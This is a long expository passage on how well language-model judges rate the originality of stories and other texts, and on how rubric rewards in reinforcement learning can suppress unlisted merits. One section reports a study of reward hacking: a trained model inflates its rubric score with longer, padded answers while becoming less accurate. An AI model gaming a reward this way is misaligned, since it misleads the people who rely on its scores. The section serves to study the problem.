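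Mapping therefore addresses contradiction but not omission, because it gives credit only for new ways of achieving purposes already on the list. The same limit applies to proofs. Ma and colleagues graded only correctness, not clarity or elegance, so a proof with a beautiful new idea scores the same 7 as a correct but tedious calculation.

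## Language models as judges of original stories

A rubric for stories that leaves out originality omits much of what readers value, whereas a marking scheme for proofs can leave out elegance without much harm. The obvious remedy is to add "originality" to the criteria. Whoever writes the rubric then doesn't have to predict what form originality will take, but the judge has to be able to recognise it.

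Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues published an early attempt, the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, in 2024. It adapts Torrance's categories into yes-or-no questions about a story, including whether its theme, thought and form are original. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) note in *CLIN* that AI stories did far worse on the test than stories by professional writers, and that LLM judges agreed only weakly with people on several dimensions.

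### Two hundred stories and eleven criteria

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using 100 stories that Reddit users had written from short premises and 20 stories from each of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, written from other premises. People and an LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria without being told who wrote them. The judge scored each criterion in a separate conversation, because scoring all eleven together had made its scores on different criteria rise and fall together.

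The table shows the average scores for six of the criteria.

| Criterion | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

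People rated the two sets of stories similarly. Only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant, and both favoured the AI stories. The language model judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven criteria and gave every AI story a 5 for originality.

The instructions probably contributed to these high scores, because they defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality, and most competent stories contain clear evidence of some fresh idea. The judge was also supposed to rate originality by comparing the story with other texts on the same topic, but it was given only one story at a time. To rate usefulness, it had to decide whether the story suited the original request, which it was not shown.

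The perfect scores show that this judge could not tell a highly original AI story from an ordinary one. The results don't show that it penalises originality. It scored human stories lower than AI stories, but people didn't find the human stories more original, so the gap is at most a penalty for human authorship.

### Why a ceiling removes the training signal

That inability matters if the score becomes a training reward. In training like Qu and colleagues' on proofs, the model learns only from each answer's advantage over the average of its group. If 16 stories all get a 5 for originality, every advantage is zero, and training makes none of them more or less likely.

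If a judge gives two stories the same originality score, the rubric's other criteria decide which one wins. Suppose an original story gets 4 for fluency, a clichéd one gets 5, and both get 5 for originality. The clichéd story wins 10 to 9. A policy trained on such scores learns only to be fluent, even though the rubric includes originality.

When a judge gives nearly every story the top score, its scores can be worse for training than no scores at all. Some training methods divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 15 stories get a 5 and the judge carelessly gives the sixteenth a 4, that story's advantage is about −3.9, while each of the others gets about +0.3. The one mistake has a large effect because the judge gave all the other stories the same score.

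### Ranking the human stories

The judge's scores for the human stories varied more, so Tutone and colleagues could check whether it ranked them as people did. They used Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of stories and asks whether both sets of scores put the pair in the same order. The version they used allows for ties:

tau = (C − D) ÷ √(J × P)

Here C is the number of pairs that the judge and people put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, J is the number the judge did not tie, and P is the number people did not tie. A value of 1 means the same ranking, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means no relation.

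Suppose people rate four stories 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 3, 5, 4 and 5. Of the six pairs of stories, the judge orders four the same way as people, reverses one and ties one. Tau is (4 − 1) ÷ √(5 × 6), or about 0.55, where 5 and 6 are the numbers of pairs not tied by the judge and by people. If the judge rates all four stories 5, it ties every pair, so the denominator is zero and tau is undefined. This is why there is no tau for the originality of the AI stories.

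For the human stories, tau was 0.31 for elaboration (the highest of the eleven criteria), 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. If there were no ties, these values would mean that the judge and the human raters ordered about 66%, 62% and 51% of story pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlations for effectiveness, novelty, surprise and usefulness were not statistically significant.

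### About two readers per story

Low agreement with people counts against a model judge only to the extent that the people's ratings are reliable. The 115 raters ranged from professors to people with no academic background, and they gave 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story. Tutone and colleagues don't report how much the raters agreed with each other.

The short-story panels of Kaufman and colleagues give an idea of the possible range. The implied correlation between two professional writers was 0.57, and between two students it was 0.10. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average rating from 2.2 writers would have a reliability of about 0.74, compared with about 0.20 for 2.2 students. A rating's correlation with a perfect measure of what it is meant to capture is the square root of the rating's reliability, so even a perfect judge would correlate only about 0.86 with the writers'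 average rating and 0.44 with the students'.

A tau of 0.23 corresponds roughly to an ordinary correlation of 0.35, though the many tied scores make this conversion imprecise. We can't tell from the study whether the raters were as inconsistent as the students, in which case the judge's result for creativity was close to the best possible, or as consistent as the writers, in which case it did poorly.

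Noise in the human ratings is a less convincing explanation for the 0.01 correlation for surprise, because the same people's ratings of elaboration did correlate with the judge's. But they may have disagreed with each other more about surprise, since some readers see a twist coming and others don't.

About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so raters who read them in Italian were reading an AI's wording. This may have hidden differences in style that were visible in the English.

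### Short answers are easier to judge

LLM judges have agreed better with people on the alternative uses task, which asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a fork. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the judge's originality scores for 139 answers had a rank correlation of 0.635 with the average of two human raters' scores, and the correlation for surprise was 0.566.

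The average of two people's ratings is more reliable than one person's, so a fairer test compares the judge with each rater separately. For originality, the judge's correlations with the two raters were 0.553 and 0.599, and the raters' correlation with each other was 0.669. For surprise, the judge's correlations were 0.500 and 0.571, and the raters' was 0.842. The judge therefore agreed with each rater nearly as well as the other rater did on originality, but clearly less well on surprise.

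Moon and colleagues also tested the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, on rating the overall quality of 750 answers to open-ended chat requests. Its ratings correlated at only 0.158 with the average of about 25 human ratings, although two halves of the human panel correlated at 0.624 with each other. The model tended to rate too generously, and the human averages were bunched near the top of the scale, which makes the answers harder to rank. The same model did better on alternative uses, so the difference must come from the task, the scale or the range of answers.

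*CLIN* falls in between. Modarres and colleagues had five people and seven LLM judges rate 200 Persian literary texts from 1 to 3. Many of the texts were a single sentence. The table compares the studies, but they use different kinds of correlation.

| Texts | Judge | Human raters per text | Scale | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human stories | Llama 3.3 70B | About 2 | 1–5 | Creativity 0.23, surprise 0.01 (tau) |
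| 139 alternative uses | Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 1–5 | Originality 0.64, surprise 0.57 (Spearman) |
| 100 human-written Persian texts | Average of seven models | 5 | 1–3 | Originality 0.40, creativity 0.34 (Spearman) |

The two studies' results are closer than they look, because the studies use different measures of correlation. Spearman's correlation, which compares positions in two rankings, is usually about one and a half times as large as tau when agreement is weak. The tau of 0.23 for the stories is therefore equivalent to a Spearman correlation of about 0.34, the same as the average for creativity in the human-written Persian texts.

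Length is one plausible reason for the better results on alternative uses. A use for a fork contains a single idea, and anyone familiar with forks knows the usual answers, whereas a story can be original in its premise, plot, structure or voice, and two readers may notice different things. But the Persian texts were also short, so length can't be the whole explanation. Judging a metaphor may depend more on taste than judging a use for a fork does.

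Modarres and colleagues tried giving the judges scored examples and having several models vote or debate, but none of these methods consistently improved the judges' agreement with people.

### A weak correlation that isn't about stories

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), Lu, Liu and colleagues had LLMs score the contributions of machine learning papers from their introductions. The LLM scores had a correlation of only 0.159 with peer reviewers' scores, and the highest correlation for any model was 0.234. Reviewers normally read the whole paper, so an introduction may not give a judge enough information. A contribution can also be important without being especially original.

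One test used 150 film plots by people, labelled creative, and 150 by models, labelled uncreative. A plot passed as creative if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three human plots and no AI plots passed, so the judge's accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing.

This poor result is largely due to the threshold, which discarded useful information in the judge's scores. The judge's average score across its criteria was 2.69 for the human plots and 2.02 for the AI plots, both well below 4. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a randomly chosen AI plot about 76% of the time. People who compared random pairs from the researchers' three datasets agreed with the labels 73% of the time.

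Lu and colleagues also found inconsistency that the choice of threshold doesn't explain. When they asked whether a practical solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional," the judge gave contradictory verdicts in about 20% of cases. A judge this sensitive to wording adds noise to any rubric, even one with well-chosen criteria.

### Passing as a substitute for a human rater

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more favorable evidence for LLM judges. The benchmark has eight creative tasks, and for its subjective measures it required judges to pass a test of whether a model could replace a human annotator. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge or that annotator agrees better with the others. A margin lets the judge win even if it does slightly worse than the annotator, and it passes if it wins more than half of these comparisons.

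For stories, the judge answered questions from the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. It passed on five, including three about originality, but Hou and colleagues kept only questions on which the judge passed and human experts agreed at least moderately with each other. They removed the originality measure from another task, which asks questions such as what would happen if people could no longer sleep, because human raters agreed too little about it. Their result is good evidence that a judge can replace people on the questions they kept, but not wherever originality matters.

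The sample was also small, at 36 stories. Language models wrote all of them, so the sample can't show whether the judge prefers AI stories to human ones, as Llama 3.3 did.

As in comparative judgement, high agreement can hide a failure to recognise rare merits. Suppose each expert finds 10% of stories original, and the experts' agreement is 0.4 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two experts will give the same answer for about 89% of stories, while a judge that always answers "no" will agree with each expert on 90%. By this standard, the judge could replace a human rater without ever recognising an original story.

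The actual judge did answer "yes" to some stories, but its instructions told it to be extra harsh and that most answers should be negative. On a set of mostly unoriginal stories, this could help it agree with experts while making it miss the original ones. A better check would include many stories that experts consider original and report how often the judge recognises them.

### Three errors with different remedies

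The Llama judge used by Tutone and colleagues preferred AI stories. They call this self-preference, but it is more accurately a preference for AI text in general, because none of the stories came from a Llama model. The preference may be partly justified, since people also gave the AI stories higher average scores on ten of the eleven criteria, though most of these differences were small.

The preference also isn't universal, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored human plots higher in the film-plot test. It could still have been biased toward AI writing if the AI plots were worse than its scores indicated. Tutone and colleagues used stories from an online forum, so their result doesn't show how Llama 3.3 would judge expert writing. A researcher could isolate the bias by having a model rephrase human stories without changing their events. If the judge's originality scores then rose while human raters'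 scores stayed the same, the judge would be rewarding AI wording.

Rewarding elaboration is a different error, which could occur even if people had written every story. In Tutone and colleagues' data, the judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its elaboration scores and unrelated to its surprise scores. People's creativity ratings were more closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. The comparison is not quite fair. People rated all eleven criteria on the same form, so a good overall impression could have raised several ratings at once. The judge scored each criterion separately and gave many 5s, so its scores varied too little to show correlations clearly.

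Hou and colleagues saw a similar problem in another task, where judges tended to score wordy answers higher and failed to mark down answers that repeated one idea in different words. The researchers reduced the problem by removing formatting, pleasantries and padding before scoring. Cleaning stories this way would be risky because a detail that looks like padding may matter later in the plot. A safer test is to add description that doesn't affect the plot and see whether the originality score rises.

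Checking whether a judge registers surprise requires another test, which compares two versions of the same story, one with a predictable ending and one with an unexpected ending that still makes sense. If people prefer the unexpected ending and the judge scores both the same, neither AI style nor length can explain the equal scores. The judge might miss the surprise because it treats a twist as just another event, or because it checks only whether there is a twist and not how well it works.

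In all three cases, the rubric lists the relevant quality but the judge applies it badly. Adding originality to the rubric made the judge score it, but not accurately. Newer judges may make fewer of these errors than Llama 3.3, which dates from December 2024, but they would need to be tested on stories whose originality people have rated reliably.

### Measuring novelty without a judge

Automatic measures avoid the judge's taste altogether. The simplest is perplexity, which measures how hard a language model finds it to predict a text:

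perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each successive token, which is a word or part of a word. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. A surprising story and a badly written one might both have high perplexity.

Tutone and colleagues found that people rated stories with higher perplexity slightly lower, with a rank correlation of −0.23 for effectiveness. The LLM judge's scores for originality and novelty had a stronger, moderate negative correlation with perplexity under the same model, so it tended to rate a story as more original when the wording was more predictable to that model. An original plot can be told in ordinary sentences, so this isn't necessarily a contradiction.

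The Creativity Index measures how much of a text's wording does not appear in a large collection of web pages, by looking for shared sequences of at least five words. Its correlation with people's creativity ratings was 0.07. In the study by Lu and colleagues, human plots scored higher than AI plots (0.72 versus 0.53), but unconventional solutions to practical problems scored about the same as conventional ones (0.76 versus 0.75). The index can apparently detect differences in phrasing between human and AI writers without measuring whose ideas are better or newer.

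The index also depends on its settings. With one collection of web text, the gap between human and AI plots was 0.22 when the researchers looked only at five-word sequences, but 0.09 when they averaged over sequences of five to eleven words.

Embedding distance is meant to compare meaning rather than wording. A model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. Tutone and colleagues calculated the average distance between the sentences within each story and found that people tended to rate stories with larger distances as less creative. But this average measures how much a story jumps around, not how much it differs from other stories. A story that wanders between clichés would score higher than one that follows a single strange idea closely. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether embedding distance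 can measure novelty.

Hou and colleagues point out that any measure of novelty needs a point of comparison. Their own measures use different ones, and models that do well on one measure can do badly on another. For example, scores for shifts in meaning within stories had a correlation of −0.25 with scores for unusual programming techniques. The programming measure can also reward code that doesn't solve the problem, because such code may contain none of the techniques that human solvers used.

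Comparing a text with others on the same topic gives a clearer answer, much as Torrance did with his lists of common answers. Modarres and colleagues included such a comparison in their originality measure for the Persian texts. They report that their simple measures matched or beat the best LLM judge given no examples, at much lower cost. Even a perfect comparison would measure only novelty, not originality, and comparison may be harder for full stories, where two texts can share a topic and most of their events but differ in the one turn that makes the second original.

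## Training on fixed rubrics and on rubrics revised during training

When developers train a model on a rubric, every score, including an unfair one, affects what the model writes later, whereas scores used only for testing leave the model unchanged. A good answer that keeps scoring below other answers in training becomes rarer, and the model may eventually stop giving it.

### From scores to advantages

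Studies of rubric rewards mostly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. As in Qu and colleagues' training on proofs, the policy (the model in training) generates a group of answers to each prompt, and an LLM judge scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

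Two safeguards slow these changes. Clipping removes the benefit of moving a probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one update. A drift penalty, with strength β, penalizes large departures from the model's original behaviour, though some researchers switch this penalty off.

Suppose a model wrote the four park plans as one group. Their scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

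| Plan | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | +1.00 |
| Plan B | 0.8 | +0.33 |
| Plan C | 0.8 | +0.33 |
| Carry-home plan | 0.5 | −1.67 |

The carry-home plan earned fewer points than the others, although no criterion in the council's rubric deducts points for removing bins. GRPO compares answers only with others in their group, so it makes any answer that scores below the group's average less likely. Here that effect is stronger than the one that makes Plan A more likely.

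A merit that the rubric doesn't list has no effect on the score by itself. If two plans meet the same criteria and one also contains a brilliant idea, both get the same advantage, so training favors neither. The merit lowers the score when it takes the place of something the rubric lists. This will often happen because an answer has limited room, and a paragraph about an unexpected idea could have been a paragraph about enforcement.

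The effect builds up over many updates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use a standard formula for the end point of a simpler kind of training, which has the drift penalty but doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

final probability ∝ original probability × e^(score ÷ β)

If the four plans start equally likely and β is 0.1, Plan A ends up with a probability of 57%, Plans B and C with 21% each, and the carry-home plan with 1%.

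### What training on fixed rubrics gains

Gunjal and colleagues' method, which uses the score on a fixed rubric as the reward, has become a standard baseline. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *RISE-RL* to train Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. They trained separate copies on writing, chat, health and science prompts, and each prompt had its own rubric. The table shows some results for the larger model.

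| Benchmark | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | Practical and other writing | 63.24 | 76.89 |
| Arena-Hard-v2 | Chat | 21.09 | 49.94 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 43.85 | 57.92 |
| MedQA | Medical multiple choice | 73.51 | 78.22 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science multiple choice | 52.61 | 55.98 |
| CreativeWriting-V3 | Stories | 64.94 | 64.93 |

These are large gains for a simple method. The multiple-choice results are especially useful evidence because those tests have answer keys, so an LLM judge's preferences can't explain the improvement.

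Creative writing is the exception. The larger model gained nothing on it, and the smaller one gained 3 points (from 40.28 to 43.30), compared with almost 15 on WritingBench. When Hou and colleagues extended the smaller model's training from 340 to 400 steps, its WritingBench score hardly changed, but its CreativeWriting-V3 score fell from 44.57 to 42.53.

This could mean that the rubrics described a complete report better than a good story. CreativeWriting-V3 combines originality with coherence, characterisation and style, so the result is not direct evidence of a penalty on originality. Progress may also be easier on WritingBench because, like the training, it scores answers with prompt-specific criteria. Fine-tuning the models on a set of high-quality answers did more harm than training with rubrics, lowering their creative-writing scores to 60.60 and 32.96.

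### Rewarding what an answer contains

A rubric score can also rise while quality declines. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions and checked separately for errors by the judge and faults in the rubric.

Three stronger models applied the same rubrics to the same answers as a check on the training judge. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. At the first check in the medical run, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the credit the policy had newly earned, and this share later rose to 65%. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion or accepting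 a related idea in place of the required one.

Training with a better judge did not solve the other problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model did worse than the original.

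| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics probably explains this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for 500 of the prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, carried 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that require the absence of errors or other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met (by weight) rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its result on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

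Its answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, and the number of incorrect claims rose. For a given prompt, though, the share of claims that were wrong did not correlate with the number of presence criteria met, so the extra errors in answers with higher presence scores seem to come mainly from making more claims. The researchers note that these are correlations and don't prove that the presence criteria caused the decline.

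The comparison "without a rubric" also used criteria that could penalize length. The judges had to rate five named qualities, including conciseness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. An answer almost three times as long was therefore likely to score badly. On HealthBench questions, where the answers grew less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

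The study did not measure originality. But a rubric that lists what an answer should include in effect describes the expected answer, and a model can nearly always raise its score by adding another expected item. An answer that is good because it leaves out the usual items, such as a park plan without bins, is unlikely to score well under such a rubric.

### Hints from the same rubric

Hou and colleagues proposed RISE-RL, a method meant to make a model explore more when it trains on a fixed rubric. The model first writes a group of answers to a prompt. RISE-RL multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of answers that fail it and adds the five highest-scoring criteria to the prompt as hints. The model then writes a second group of answers. RISE-RL keeps those that score above the first group's average on the full rubric and trains the model to give them without the hints. After an early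 phase, the hints stop and ordinary GRPO continues.

On CreativeWriting-V3, the larger model scored 70.96 this way, 6 points more than with plain rubric training, and the smaller one scored 46.73, a gain of 3.4. Hou and colleagues evaluated each trained model three times and got similar scores each time, but they don't report repeated training runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

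The original 4-billion-parameter model and its trained versions also wrote six stories each for 32 prompts, and an LLM judge compared the sets for diversity. RISE-RL's diversity score was 5.8% higher than the original model's. If the original model scored about 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, the difference is only about 0.03. The judge looked for variety of expression, such as different openings, viewpoints and tones, and was told not to require different plots or themes, so six versions of one familiar idea could score well.

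For the park plans, the most important missed criterion would be enforcement (weight 2, missed by two plans), followed by more bins (weight 3, missed by one). RISE-RL would therefore prompt the model to include more bins. RISE-RL helps a model find new ways to satisfy the listed criteria, but it cannot detect a merit that they leave out.

### Adding criteria during training

A marker can read the answers and add criteria for merits that a fixed rubric misses, which Sadler called emergent criteria. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) automated this with a method called OnlineRubrics, described in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*.

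1. For each prompt, the current model and a control model write eight answers each. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. Another language model, the extractor, compares the answers in pairs. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into new criteria with weights.
3. The extractor's output goes through a check that removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
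4. The judge scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO uses these scores.

Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. The rubric has one criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an unnecessary detail about solubility in acid. Both get 9 points, so training doesn't favor either one. Comparing the two answers could lead the extractor to reward the first addition and discourage the second.

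The example also shows a danger that the researchers do not mention. Nobody checks the extractor's output before the update, even though it determines what counts as a merit. The "useful" addition here is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, and a criterion based on it would train the model to repeat the error.

The table compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before training, after training on fixed human-written rubrics, and after training on the same rubrics with OnlineRubrics. The control here was the policy from the previous step.

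| Measure | Before | Fixed rubrics | OnlineRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, chat win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, chat win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 34.7 | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.5 |

Rezaei and colleagues report that OnlineRubrics improves on fixed rubrics by up to 8%. Correcting for judges' preference for long answers reduces the largest gain, on AlpacaEval, from 8.6 points to 2.4, and eliminates the whole gain from fixed rubrics. OnlineRubrics still has a small but fairly consistent advantage.

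Comparing answers seems important to the method. When the extractor saw only one answer at a time, the AlpacaEval win rate was 48.1 and the GPQA score was 33.6, lower than before training.

### What the extractor prefers

The recurring themes that Rezaei and colleagues report in the new criteria include evidence, reproducibility, practicality, clear organisation and causal reasoning, but not surprise or originality. Rewarding practicality may even work against unusual proposals, just as a feasibility score can hurt a risky grant application.

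The extractor also sets the weights, and a small difference in weight can reverse the result. Suppose it compares the carry-home plan with Plan A and adds the criterion "less rubbish to collect", which only the carry-home plan meets. The weight it gives that criterion can determine which plan scores higher.

| Change to the park rubric | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Carry-home plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
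| None | +1.00 | +0.33 | +0.33 | −1.67 |
| New criterion with weight 3 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| New criterion with weight 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Weight 3, and "more bins" becomes "says where the rubbish will go" | 0.00 | −0.82 | −0.82 | +1.63 |

Training still makes the carry-home plan less likely when the added criterion has a weight of 3, but at a weight of 4 training favours the plan as strongly as Plan A. The last row also rewords the criterion that contradicts the plan. OnlineRubrics only adds criteria, so the ones it adds have to outweigh the contradictory one.

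### How much harm an omission can do

Rezaei and colleagues support their method with a bound on the damage that missing criteria can cause. Training adjusts a model along a gradient, which is the direction of change that most increases the expected reward. An incomplete rubric gives a slightly wrong gradient, and the bound limits the error:

size of the gradient error ≤ S × (total weight of the omitted criteria)

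S measures how sensitive the model's answer probabilities are to changes in its parameters. The total uses absolute values, so a missing penalty counts as much as a missing reward.

The proof starts from the rubric's error on an answer, which is the sum of the weights of the omitted criteria that the answer meets. Only differences between answers affect training, so an error that was the same for every answer would have no effect. The gradient error therefore depends on how much the rubric's error varies between answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient error is at most S times the standard deviation of the rubric's error, which can't be larger than the total omitted weight.

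The published proof mistakenly treats the last step as an equality, but the bound still holds. The bound could be twice as tight, since a standard deviation is at most half the range of possible values.

However, adding a criterion for a real merit can lower the bound without lowering the error, because it can penalise responses that have a different merit. Suppose half of a model's detective stories reveal the murderer at the start and build suspense, while the other half hide the murderer until the end. Both approaches deserve one point, and the rubric lists neither. Every story is missing one point, so the omissions do no harm. If an extractor adds only "hides the murderer until the end", the omitted weight falls from 2 to 1 and the bound is halved, but stories that hide the murderer now score one point more than equally good stories that don't.

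The bound also assumes that true quality is a weighted list of criteria that is longer than the rubric. Gupta and colleagues' theorem about finite lists of criteria doesn't assume this. Quality can depend on criteria in a way that no weighted sum of them captures. Suppose, for example, that an absurd plot works only with deadpan narration, an ordinary plot works only with lively narration, and all four combinations are equally common. Then half of the stories with absurd plots are good, and so are half of those with deadpan narration. Neither criterion predicts quality, and neither does any weighted sum of the two.

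A third criterion, "the narration suits the plot", would solve this case. The theorem then guarantees that the three criteria fail to capture some other measure, provided there are enough different answers. With k criteria, k + 2 different answers are enough. With fewer, the guarantee can fail. In the park example, the five criteria can put the four plans in any order if the weights can be negative.

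Sensible weights are positive, and no set of positive weights can rank the carry-home plan above Plan C, because Plan C meets every criterion that the carry-home plan meets and also adds bins. The practical obstacle in this example is therefore the rubric writer's belief that more bins would always be better, not the theorem.

### Telling excellent answers from great ones

Zhang and colleagues argue that mistakes about the best answers do the most damage. They rank answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and derive the chance that the trained model's answer beats a random answer from the original model:

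win rate = ∫ t(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ ∫ e^(u/β) du, with u from 0 to 1

Here u is an answer's rank according to the rubric and t(u) is its true rank. The exponential gives far more weight to answers that the rubric ranks highly, because training makes those answers common. With β at 0.02, a perfect rubric gives a win rate of 98%. A rubric that reverses the order of the worst tenth of answers still gives 98%, but one that reverses the order of the best tenth gives 92%.

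This matters for originality if original answers are often among the best. But the theory can't directly describe a penalty on originality, because it assumes that a rubric's score depends only on an answer's true quality. Two equally good answers would always get the same score, even if only one was conventional.

Zhang and colleagues revised rubrics before training to better distinguish among the best answers. They scored answers from strong models with the current rubric, then had GPT-4.1 compare the top two and add or refine criteria to separate them. They repeated this several times for each prompt. In one medical example, two great answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for stating that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

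They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the rubrics. On medical questions, its win rate against a stronger version of the model rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% with rubrics refined on four varied pairs of great answers. In finance, it rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so part of the gain may come from matching its preferences. However, the model trained on refined rubrics also scored higher on HealthBench (0.351 versus 0.300), which uses physicians' criteria.

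The rubrics remained weak at comparing answers from the stronger model, where the theory requires them to be accurate. The initial rubrics picked the answer GPT-4.1 preferred in 40.3% of pairs, which rose to 47.9% after refinement on four varied pairs. In more than half of the pairs, then, the rubric either reversed GPT-4.1's preference or could not separate the answers. Because ties count as wrong, a score below 50% doesn't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing.

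Zhang and colleagues also classified the changes to the medical rubrics. The most common type, at 16.7%, required an explicit statement. Only 5.6% broadened a criterion to accept several approaches, the change most likely to remove a contradiction. Comparing great answers may therefore make a rubric more demanding without making it much more open to unusual methods.

### Replacing criteria that every answer meets

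A rubric also becomes less useful as the model improves, because a criterion that every answer meets no longer affects the advantages. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces such criteria during training. When all eight answers to a prompt get full marks on a criterion, a language model can write a replacement based on differences between those answers. The judge then rescores the same answers, and the other criteria stay the same.

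They tested this on scripts for short videos, using a 4-billion-parameter model and twelve fixed measures of quality. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.66 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 71.98 |
| Replacements that reward a desired quality | 73.96 |
| Replacements of both kinds | 74.63 |
| Replacements that penalise an observed flaw | 75.80 |

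Penalising flaws worked best, with a gain of 3.82 points over fixed rubrics. Tian and colleagues note that a criterion about a flaw leaves open how the writer removes the flaw. This seems to be an advantage for original work over the presence criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues found in large numbers. Many different endings would avoid the flaw "the ending doesn't follow from the plot", but few of them would meet the criterion "the hero defeats the villain".

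The clearest evidence that the revision itself helps comes from comparing runs that started from the same model. Tian and colleagues used a simpler version of the method, with one rubric for each of three types of video. They took the model at the first revision and trained one copy for 20 more steps with the original rubric and another with the revised rubric, on the same data in the same order. The copy trained with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher after five steps and 0.79 points higher after 20. The difference is small and comes from one pair of runs per video type, but the revised rubric did better for all three types.

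Revision doesn't always help. Two earlier methods that Tian and colleagues adapted to the same task scored 71.61 and 70.37, while the corresponding fixed rubrics scored 72.81 and 71.98. One of these methods keeps the initial criteria alongside a changing set of extra ones, so simply adding criteria for differences between answers doesn't guarantee improvement.

Which flaws the criteria target also depends on the taste of the model that writes them. In one of the paper's examples, eight ghost stories all got full marks for including the required elements. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its clues. One story got 0 because it presented the ghost as a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained. That may have been careless plotting, but many admired ghost stories leave such events unexplained, and a model trained on the new criterion would learn to explain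 them.

RARE would do little for the carry-home plan. Public information is the only criterion that all four plans meet, so it is the only one RARE could replace. If "less rubbish to collect" replaced it at the same weight, the carry-home plan's advantage would rise from −1.67 to −1.41. "More bins" would stay because the carry-home plan fails it, and RARE keeps any criterion that separates the answers, even one that separates them wrongly.

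### Merits that seldom appear

Criteria extracted from model answers can only reflect ideas that some model has produced. If a model produces a certain original idea in 1% of its answers, a group of eight answers has about an 8% chance of containing it, and three passes through the data have a 21% chance. These estimates are too high if the old rubric undervalues the idea, because training then makes it rarer before the extractor receives an answer containing it. Taking answers from stronger models, as Zhang and colleagues did, widens the search, but only to ideas that those models produce.

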